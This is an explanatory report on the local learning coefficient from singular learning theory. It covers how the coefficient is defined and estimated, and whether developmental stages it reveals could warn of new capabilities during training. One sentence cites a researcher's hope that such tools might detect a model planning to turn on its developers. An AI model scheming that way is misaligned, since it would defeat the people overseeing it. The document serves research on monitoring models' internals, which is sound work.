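# The Local Learning Coefficient and Developmental Stages as Indicators of Model Capability

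## The proposed indicator and the terms it depends on

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, describes a neural network at one moment of its training. Roughly, it measures how many ways there are to change the network's internal settings without making its predictions worse, and researchers treat it as a measure of the network's complexity. They have estimated the LLC repeatedly during training, found that the curve rises, falls and levels off, and used the points where it levels off to divide training into developmental stages. If those stages mark the arrival of new abilities, the LLC could serve as an indicator of capability, and a developer could detect the change by measuring the model's internals instead of waiting for a test to show it.

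Such a reading is useful to developers because the average loss, which they already track during training, usually falls smoothly, while particular abilities can appear within a short stretch of training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this matters for safety because dangerous abilities can form as abruptly as ordinary ones.

### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

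A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better prediction, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training consists of many thousands of steps. Each step runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in a direction that should lower it. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so a researcher can test years later what the model could do at that step.

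Averaging hides sudden changes in the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) explain why in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. If the loss on each kind of text follows an S-shaped curve, staying flat, dropping quickly and going flat again, and the drops come at different times, then the sum of many such curves is a smooth slope on which no single drop stands out. Most abilities also concern only a small share of all tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve". The LLC is one way to look for these hidden changes, and Kangaslahti and colleagues used another. They split the change in loss by individual example and by direction of movement through the parameters, then grouped examples whose curves bend at similar times. In a small model that adds three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their plain loss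 curves recovered only the position of each digit, while the finer split also recovered carrying.

Much of the evidence on when abilities appear comes from one family of public models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) up to step 143,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the suite to ten training runs at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches, so researchers can check whether a result recurs across runs.

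Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to date the arrival of simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a step that varied with the seed. Larger models learned the abilities earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. van der Wal and colleagues found a much more regular pattern, with non-random answers beginning around step 1,000 at every size and seed. The two findings are compatible, since van der Wal and colleagues looked at whole benchmarks and Baherwani and colleagues mostly followed single prompts. Because the timing of a particular ability varies between runs, a schedule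 taken from an earlier run is not enough to warn of its arrival.

Some of the suddenness may come from how models are scored. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers first described "emergent abilities" as ones that small models lack and larger models suddenly show. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match produce the jump, and that smoother measures of the same models improve steadily with size. Baherwani and colleagues answer that their jumps appear in the probability itself, which is continuous. That answer is only partly convincing, because a steady fall in loss can produce a sharp rise in probability. If the loss on a token falls one nat at a time from 7 to 1, its probability climbs from about 0.1% to 37%, and well over half of that climb comes in the last step. Their checkpoints are also about two billion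 tokens apart for most of the run, so a change that looks abrupt could have been spread over that many tokens. The best-studied sudden change does not depend on either point, since it shows up in the loss.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that all read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, and every later layer adds its result to it. A layer usually has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position (the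 attention pattern), mixes information from those positions in that proportion, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier parts of its input to predict later parts better. The model's parameters stay fixed, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. For example, a person relies on in-context learning when they put three translated sentences into a prompt and ask for a fourth. Olsson and colleagues measure it more broadly, as how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In their models, this difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between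 roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. The ordinary loss curve also has a small bump during that rise.

In the same window the models formed induction circuits. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head in the earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the head in the later layer attends mostly to positions with that record, in this case "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, but it can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel during training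 and found that the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley".

The shared timing could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. One-layer models, which cannot pair heads in this way, never showed the jump, but it appeared after a small architectural change that lets a single layer do what the pair does. Removing the induction heads from small models took away much of their in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later removal experiment in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest perform much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little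 effect. The test used artificial token sequences, so it supports a large role for induction heads in that kind of task but does not show how much they contribute to tasks such as following a long set of instructions.

### Capability, score and structure

The induction circuit is a structure in the parameters, continuing repeated text is a capability, and the 500th-token measure is a score. These are easy to confuse, and the case for the LLC as an indicator depends on distinguishing them.

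*ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, treats a capability as something that tests provide evidence for but nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists ways this evidence can mislead, including test questions that were in the training data, mistakes in the answer key, and harmless rewordings that drastically change the result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when average performance over a range of similar questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention on the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training; a low score could reflect either.

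Internal structure can also form without a matching change in capability. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. The earlier model then recovered most of the later model's performance. So most of what the task needed was already in place, but testing the earlier model on the task would not have revealed it.

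The LLC describes how the loss behaves when the parameters change slightly. It is not itself a circuit, a capability or a score, and any link to one of these has to be shown.

### Singular learning theory and its use on networks

Many different settings of a neural network's parameters give exactly the same behaviour, which makes the network "singular" in the sense used in *Patterning* (2026) and the rest of this literature. Textbook statistics mostly deals with models that have a single best setting given enough data, where moving away from it in any direction makes the fit worse. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate a model's residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and (leaving aside a normalization step) the model computes the same thing as before. This freedom exists at every checkpoint, but others appear and disappear during training.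 If the matrix through which an attention head writes its output is zero, the head's remaining parameters can take any value without affecting the model's output, which is no longer true once training has put the head to use. Such freedom is called degeneracy, and the LLC measures it around one particular setting of the parameters. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a small LLC means that many nearby settings reach a similarly low loss.

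The mathematician Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to build the theory of such models, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). He studied Bayesian learning, which keeps a weight on every possible parameter setting and revises the weights as data arrive. Training a neural network instead follows a single path through the settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes how later researchers applied the theory to neural networks. Susan Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that it could serve as a framework for deep learning, and Edmund Lau and colleagues then defined the LLC and devised a way to estimate it in large networks.

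In Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland credits the mathematician Daniel Murfet with proposing the programme of applying these ideas to AI alignment. Hoogland directs Timaeus, a research organization that works on the applications while Murfet and his students concentrate on the theory. Hoogland calls the study of change over training developmental interpretability, and describes it as half of the work. The other half takes a single checkpoint and varies the data. He hopes that the tools will one day detect a model planning to turn on its developers.

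The central study of stages, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025), comes from the same group of researchers, including Wei and Murfet. It tracked the LLC through the training of two small transformers and found that most of the stages identified by the LLC coincided with changes in structure or behaviour, including the formation of the induction circuit. The paper calls this "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked, but a warning system would need much more evidence than this.

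### Five premises

To rely on the LLC as an indicator of capability, a developer has to accept five claims.

1. **The estimate measures a real property of the network.** The LLC has an exact definition, but the figure on the developer's screen comes out of a sampling procedure whose settings somebody had to choose.
2. **Changes in the estimate mark real stages.** A curve can bend for many reasons, and the bends have to correspond to some reorganization inside the model.
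3. **An observer can recognize the change before behaviour changes.** This has to hold during training, with only the checkpoints saved so far.
4. **The method works in large models.** The language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied has about 3 million parameters. The largest Pythia model has some four thousand times as many.
5. **A stage tells which capability follows.** Otherwise the developer learns that something is happening and has to guess what.

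Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. An estimate can be far from the true LLC and still change direction at the right moments, in which case the first premise fails but the second holds. Stages can be real but become visible only after the tests have detected the new ability; the LLC would then be useful for studying finished training runs but not as a warning. The indicator might work at 3 million parameters and fail at 12 billion because the sampling becomes unreliable or takes too much compute. If only the fifth premise fails, the developer still has a signal to stop and test broadly, but no indication of which tests to run.

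## What the local learning coefficient measures

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define the LLC exactly, in terms of volume. A trained network's parameters are surrounded by a region of other settings whose loss is almost as low. The LLC describes how fast the volume of this region shrinks as the meaning of "almost" gets stricter.

### The volume of low-loss settings

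Let w stand for the whole list of d parameters and L(w) for the loss, averaged over the full distribution of data and not just over a finite sample. Let w\* be a local minimum, so that no setting within some small ball around w\* has a lower loss. Now pick a small tolerance ε and collect all the settings in the ball whose loss is less than L(w\*) + ε. V(ε) is the volume of that set, which is a length if the model has one parameter and an area if it has two. As ε goes to zero,

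V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The exponent λ is the LLC. The number m, called the multiplicity, is a positive whole number, and c is a positive constant that depends on the size of the ball and the steepness of the loss.

When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and dividing ε by 10,000 divides the volume by 10,000^λ. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so a larger share of the neighbouring settings stays within even a strict tolerance. In this sense, a low LLC means high degeneracy. When m is larger than 1, the logarithm slows the shrinking a little, but λ still sets the main rate because the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/ε.

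### Four losses worked by hand

For a model with a single parameter w and loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 narrows the w² interval 100-fold and the w⁴ interval only 10-fold.

If a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is (u+v)², then raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the region where the loss is below ε is a diagonal strip with an area of about 4ε^(1/2). The exponent of ε is λ, so λ is 1/2, the same as for one ordinary parameter, although the model has two.

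The loss u²v² is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. This loss arises when a network multiplies its input by u and v and the correct output is always zero. If either parameter is zero, the other can take any value without changing the loss. The low-loss region is a cross whose four arms get thinner away from the origin, and its area is 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The second term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin. Elsewhere on the axes, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

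| Loss | Size of region at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Size at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Shrinks by | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | 0.040 | 0.00040 | about 100 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 0.224 | 0.0041 | about 55 | 1/2 | 2 |

Fitting a plain power law to the size of the region for u²v² at these two tolerances would give an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5. The logarithm causes this error, which shrinks very slowly as ε decreases.

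The name "multiplicity" comes from an equivalent definition. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, raise the excess loss to a power s, integrate it over the neighbourhood, and find the poles of the resulting formula, which are the values of s where it becomes infinite. For w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(2s+1), which has a pole at s = −1/2, and λ is the absolute value of that pole, 1/2. For u²v², the integral is the square of the same expression, so the pole is in the same place but has order 2. The multiplicity m is this order.

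When the loss is not a simple product, one first changes coordinates to make it a product of powers, u₁^k₁ ⋯ u_d^k_d. The change stretches volume by a factor that is also a product of powers, u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d. Then λ is the smallest value of (h+1)/k across the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For example, polar coordinates turn the loss (u²+v²)⁴ into r⁸ with a stretching factor of r, so λ = (1+1)/8 = 1/4. Calculating the area directly gives the same exponent, since the low-loss region is a disc of radius ε^(1/8) and area πε^(1/4). As *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) recounts, Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic function (one that has a convergent power series around each point). Because h and k are whole numbers, λ is always a rational number.

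### Why neural networks fall below d/2

Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information is positive in every direction. The second condition means that any small change to the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. Near its minimum, the loss of such a model is quadratic in all d directions. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is then an ellipsoid whose d axes are each proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Every regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2, whatever data it has learned.

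Each form of degeneracy lowers λ below d/2. Hoogland and colleagues explain that, in simple cases, a parameter with no effect on the loss lowers it by 1/2, and one whose effect is quartic instead of quadratic lowers it by 1/4. Rotating a transformer's residual stream also has no effect on the loss. A 512-dimensional stream has 130,816 independent rotations, which alone can put λ about 65,000 below d/2. The rotations lower λ equally at every checkpoint, so any change in the LLC during training must have another cause.

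Calculating λ exactly for a realistic network is very hard. The best-understood case is the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. Lau and colleagues applied a formula by Miki Aoyagi to randomly drawn deep linear networks with between 2 and 800 hidden layers. λ fell as depth increased, even though deeper networks have more parameters. For other networks, mathematicians mostly have upper bounds. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026), the bound for very wide networks grows as the number of hidden units raised to a power below one, while the parameter count grows in proportion to the number of units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* obtains its bounds by computing the exponent on only part of the neighbourhood. That part never has more volume than the whole,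 so its volume cannot shrink more slowly and its exponent is at least λ. Nobody has an exact value for a large transformer, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling.

### Curvature, flatness and coordinates

The losses u²+v² and (u+v)² both have two parameters, but their LLCs are 1 and 1/2, so the LLC differs from a parameter count. It is harder to distinguish from measures of flatness, because these also describe the shape of the loss around a minimum.

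Most flatness measures start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along d perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. According to *Flatness After All?* (2025), the trace is the leading measure of flatness in current work. Even with one parameter, losses with the same LLC can have different traces. The losses w² and 100w² have traces of 2 and 200, but λ is 1/2 for both, because the steepness affects only the constant c. Losses with the same trace can also have different LLCs. At w = 0, w⁴ and a constant loss both have a trace of zero, but λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the constant loss.

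The trace also depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right multiplier is 1, so that the loss is (ab−1)². The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, but the trace of the Hessian, 2(a²+b²), is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. A researcher who used the trace to measure complexity would rate the same function about fifty times more complex at the second setting. λ is 1/2 at both settings and everywhere else on the curve ab = 1.

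More generally, the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and leaves the loss of each setting unchanged, as Lau and colleagues prove. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that varies from place to place but stays between two positive constants. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so the exponent is the same. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the same result for analytic changes of coordinates. The volume at a particular ε can change, however, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses that volume as one of its definitions of flatness. The inverse must be smooth for the LLC to stay the same. For example, replacing w by s³ turns w² into s⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6, although each value of w still corresponds to exactly one value of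 s.

A minimum can have a higher LLC than another and still be flatter in the everyday sense of having a wider basin. At a loss tolerance ε of 0.0001, the basin of the quadratic w²/1,000,000 extends to w = 10, while that of the quartic w⁴ extends only to w = 0.1. Yet the quadratic's LLC is 1/2 and the quartic's is 1/4. The quartic basin is wider only when ε is below 10⁻¹², far smaller than any difference in loss that matters in practice. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise readers not to picture the LLC as "basin broadness".

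### Hessian rank and Fisher information

The rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature, comes closer to the LLC than the trace does. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank is at most 2λ at a local minimum. They choose coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares, where r is the rank, plus a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the low-loss region, so it cannot raise the exponent. The r squares alone give an exponent of r/2, so λ is at least r/2.

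The two sides can differ because a quartic direction, like a completely free one, adds nothing to the rank. Muta and Imaizumi analyze a 26-parameter network that multiplies three inputs by one matrix and the result by a second matrix to give ten outputs. The target is a map of rank one, so part of the network is not needed. They take three parameter settings that all compute the target exactly and find LLCs of 7, 10.5 and 7, where a regular model would have 13. At one of the two settings with an LLC of 7, the Hessian has rank 14, twice the LLC. At the other, the rank is only 12, and higher-order terms account for the rest of the LLC. The LLC is therefore a property of the parameter setting and not of the function the network computes, since all three settings compute the same function but their LLCs are not all equal.

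The Fisher information has the same limitation, because it equals the Hessian when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits the true distribution perfectly. For example, suppose two models fit a normal distribution with variance 1 to data whose true mean is zero, and the mean is w² in the first model and w³ in the second. Their excess losses are w⁴/2 and w⁶/2, so their LLCs at w = 0 are 1/4 and 1/6. The Fisher information there is zero in both models, as it would be for a parameter with no effect, because it captures only first-order changes in the predictions.

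### Complexity as the length of a message

Calling λ a measure of complexity needs a justification beyond the geometry. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, provide one by relating it to the length of a message. A sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture. The sender first transmits a description of a trained network to limited precision, then the data in a code that spends few bits on whatever this network considers likely. The redundancy, R_n, is the number of bits this takes beyond what the sender would need if both sides already knew the true distribution. If the data points are independent and some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly, then a code of this two-part form exists with

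R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded, with high probability, as n grows.

The formula comes from a trade-off in how precisely the sender specifies a distribution. The sender chooses from a finite list of distributions, spaced so that everything the network can express lies within ε of some entry. The length of an entry's name is the logarithm of the total parameter volume divided by V(ε), so entries that occupy more parameter space get shorter names. Using an entry that is off by ε lengthens the encoded data by about nε. A finer list reduces this extra length but requires longer names, and the total is smallest when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which keeps the extra length bounded. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives the two leading terms.

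With a million data points, a parameter that affects the loss as w² has to be right to within about 1/1,000, which takes 10 bits. One that affects it as w⁴ only has to be right to within about 1/32, which takes 5 bits, and a parameter with no effect takes none. Each number of bits is λ times the base-2 logarithm of a million, with λ equal to 1/2, 1/4 and 0 respectively. In this sense, a network's complexity is the total number of bits needed to specify its parameters to this precision.

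The theorem concerns the learning coefficient of the whole parameter space, which is the smallest LLC among the best parameter settings. For a single trained network, Urdshals and colleagues offer a less formal argument. Rounding the parameters to a grid places the network in a small cube. If the cube's volume can be no larger than that of the low-loss region, each parameter needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. But the cube must also fit inside the region, and a long, thin region can have enough volume and still be too narrow. The link between the LLC and practical compression therefore rests partly on their experiments with Pythia models.

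### Why the LLC does not count skills

A network with a higher LLC is not necessarily more capable. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that blends two functions, giving weight w⁸ to the identity function and weight 1−w⁸ to a random lookup table. If the true function is the identity, the best setting is w = 1, and λ is 1/2. If it is the lookup table, the best setting is w = 0, and λ is only 1/16, because the eighth power makes the loss change very little near 0. In ordinary terms, though, the lookup table is far more complex. The LLC measures how hard it is to specify a solution within one architecture, and a different architecture can reverse which of two solutions has the higher LLC.

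Lau and colleagues wrote this partly in reply to Skalse, who had argued that it is circular to explain networks' apparent preference for simple functions by their preference for a low LLC. They accept the point in general but find the example contrived, because the parameters of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two finished programs. They also think the LLC might track a more universal kind of complexity in neural networks. This is a conjecture, so an indicator of capability should not depend on it.

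Even within one architecture, learning can raise or lower the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues note that a network can reach the same loss by memorizing its training data, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. Replacing the first solution with the second would make a network simpler and more capable, while memorizing a list of names would make it more complex without adding a skill that anyone would test for. Since λ is a single number, it also doesn't show which text the extra precision helps the network predict.

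Urdshals and colleagues say explicitly that their theory covers a model's ability to compress text and is not strong enough to describe its capabilities. Most tests of capability use a long answer to a prompt, and the statistics of such sequences probably violate the theorem's assumptions. Tokens in a text are not independent either, though one can treat each full-length chunk of training text as a single independent data point. The theory does not yet cover abilities that a model gains after its initial training, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

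### What the definition assumes

The volume law holds for analytic losses. ReLU, a common component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks this condition because it has a kink. Muta and Imaizumi compared estimated LLCs with Hessian eigenvalues in small networks. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues was at most about twice the estimated LLC, as their theorem would suggest. The ReLU results did not clearly support this limit, but the networks' true LLCs are unknown, so errors in the estimates could also explain the discrepancy. The results about message length also require a limit on how much the log-likelihood can fluctuate near the best settings. This condition holds automatically when the model can reproduce the truth, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

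The definition also requires a local minimum. At a checkpoint midway through training, the loss can usually still fall in some direction. The settings with lower loss then stay in the low-loss region however small ε becomes, so V(ε) approaches a positive number instead of zero. As a result, the exponent no longer describes degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this but still apply the estimator to every checkpoint.

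λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance ε goes to zero, so it is sensitive to details that have no practical effect. Adding a tiny quadratic term to the quartic loss, giving w⁴ + 0.0001w², raises the exact LLC from 1/4 to 1/2, and would do so however small the added term was. The two terms are equal at w = 0.01, where each is 10⁻⁸. At tolerances well above that, the basin narrows almost exactly as it does for w⁴, and a measured exponent would be close to 1/4. For a trained network, the exponent measured at realistic differences in loss can therefore be quite far from the theoretical LLC.

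## How the coefficient is estimated in a neural network

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling, because nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly in a network with millions of parameters. They draw many parameter settings close to a checkpoint, favouring those with a low loss, and calculate how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's. If it is only slightly higher, low-loss settings are plentiful nearby and the estimate is low.

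### The estimator and why it works

Let w\* be the parameters at the checkpoint and ℓ_n(w) the loss of a setting w, averaged over n data points. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ_n(w)] − ℓ_n(w\*)),

where E stands for the average over settings w that follow the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ ℓ_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

This distribution is called the localized tempered posterior. Its first term makes settings with higher loss less likely, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly. With β = 1, loss affects the probability as it would in an ordinary Bayesian posterior, and a smaller β weakens the effect. The second term makes settings farther from the checkpoint less likely, and its coefficient γ is called the localization strength.

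The volume law explains why this average gives an exponent. If K is the excess loss of a setting and the multiplicity is 1, the volume of settings with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ, so the density of settings at excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The distribution weights each setting by exp(−nβK). The excess loss of a random draw therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. For the one-parameter loss w⁴, the result is exactly 1/4. This argument leaves out the localization term and is valid only if the volume law holds at the losses the samples reach.

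Lau and colleagues derive the formula from the free energy, a Bayesian score for a region of parameters. For large n, the free energy is roughly n times the loss plus λ log n, so λ could be found from the free energy. The free energy is too hard to compute directly, but Watanabe showed in 2013 that the average of nℓ_n(w) at β = 1/log n has the same leading terms, which is why this β is the standard choice. The theory confines w to a small ball around the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with the softer γ term because a hard boundary is difficult to enforce during sampling. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the replacement still gives the LLC for suitable values of γ.

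### One run, step by step

Researchers draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran it on every checkpoint of their 3-million-parameter language model.

The run starts at the checkpoint, w = w\*. Each step takes a batch of m = 100 texts, computes the loss ℓ_m on the batch and its gradient, and changes the parameters by

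Δw = −(η/2) [nβ ∇ℓ_m(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise,

where η is the step size and the noise is an independent normal random number for each parameter, with variance η. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss and the γ term moves them back towards the checkpoint. With η = 0.001 and γ = 100 (a table in the paper has 200), the γ term undoes 5% of the distance from the checkpoint at every step, while the noise moves each parameter by about 0.03. A parameter with no effect on the loss ends up fluctuating by about 0.1 around its starting value, and it takes a few dozen steps to get there.

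A chain is one such sequence of steps, here 200 long. The early steps are still close to the checkpoint, where the loss is lower than it is after the chain settles, so including them lowers the estimate. Researchers usually discard these steps, called burn-in. For their other model, a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input, Hoogland and colleagues ran chains of 5,000 steps and dropped the first 1,000. Lau and colleagues dropped 90% of each chain in their largest tests.

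For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains from the same checkpoint. To compute the estimate, one averages the loss over all the steps kept from all the chains, subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, and multiplies the difference by nβ. The batch losses need no extra computation, since each step already computes one to get its gradient. In this model nβ = 21.7, so an average loss one nat above the checkpoint's would give an estimate of 21.7.

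### Choosing the settings

The dataset size n appears in the formulas only in the product nβ. With the standard β = 1/log n, a dataset of one million examples gives nβ ≈ 72,400. Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the batch size m and use m/log m, which is 21.7 for m = 100. They did this because nβ multiplies the gradient, so a large value requires a tiny step size to keep the chain stable. The noise term is then too weak relative to the gradient, and the sampler needs bigger batches and longer chains to explore the neighbourhood.

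The lower nβ also changes the scale of the estimate. One unit corresponds to about 0.00001 nats of excess loss at nβ = 72,400, but to 0.046 nats at 21.7. At the lower value, an estimate of 50 would mean that the sampled models predict text 2.3 nats worse than the checkpoint, which is several times the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues' models gained from in-context learning. Such an estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood, in which many samples have lost much of what the model had learned.

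Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend checking it by calculating what share of SGLD's steps the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) would have accepted. MALA is an older, slower sampler that computes the loss on the whole dataset and rejects some steps to cancel numerical errors, whereas SGLD accepts every step. Lau and colleagues aim for a share of 90 to 95%. A lower share is a sign of numerical error, and the step size should then be reduced. Their paper advises increasing it, which looks like a slip because it contradicts their own explanation of what a low share means.

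To choose the other settings, one watches the loss along the chain, which should rise from the checkpoint's value and then stay flat. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. Hoogland and colleagues chose the smallest γ that kept the chain from escaping to a better minimum, and the largest β they could, up to 1/log n. They searched a grid of settings on final checkpoints and then tried the best ones on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make the estimate diverge near the beginning.

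| Setting | Effect if too small | Effect if too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The chain ends before it has settled, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors build up, and the estimate is too high or infinite |
| Chain length | The estimate is too low | The run costs more, and the chain has more time to find a lower minimum |
| Localization strength γ | The chain can escape to lower loss, and the estimate can become negative | The γ term outweighs the gradient, and the estimate stops responding to the shape of the loss |
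| nβ | Gently curved directions hardly count | The chain needs tiny steps and many more of them |
| Batch size m | The gradients are noisier | Each step costs more |

Batch size seems to matter least. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect over the range they tried. They found the same for the number of examples they drew the batches from, once that number was large enough.

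### How the estimate depends on scale

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for calculating the estimate without sampling when the loss near the checkpoint is quadratic. They write τ for nβ and r² for 1/γ, so r is how far a parameter would spread under localization alone.

Take a single direction with curvature μ, where moving a distance u raises the loss by μu²/2. The localized posterior is then a normal distribution whose variance is r²/(1 + τr²μ). The average excess loss is μ/2 times this variance, and multiplying by τ gives the estimate. The contributions of separate directions add up, so

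λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ).

The direction contributes almost the full 1/2 that it contributes to the exact LLC if τr²μ is much larger than 1, and almost nothing if τr²μ is much smaller than 1. The table shows the result for a model with two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.001. Both directions are quadratic, so the exact LLC is 1.

| τr² | Contribution of μ = 1 | Contribution of μ = 0.001 | Estimate |
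|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.49995 | 0.455 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5000 | 0.4995 | 1.00 |

At τr² = 100, the estimator treats the gently curved direction almost as if it were free. This is not due to sampling error, because the formula gives the exact average. An estimate therefore counts the directions that are steep enough to matter at the chosen scale. How steep that is depends on nβ and γ, so an estimate reported without them is incomplete.

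A direction makes half of its full contribution to the estimate when its curvature equals γ/(nβ). With Hoogland and colleagues' settings for the language model, that curvature is 4.6. With Lau and colleagues' settings for networks of 100 million parameters, it would be about 0.00001, provided the chains were long enough. Estimates from the two studies are therefore not on a common scale.

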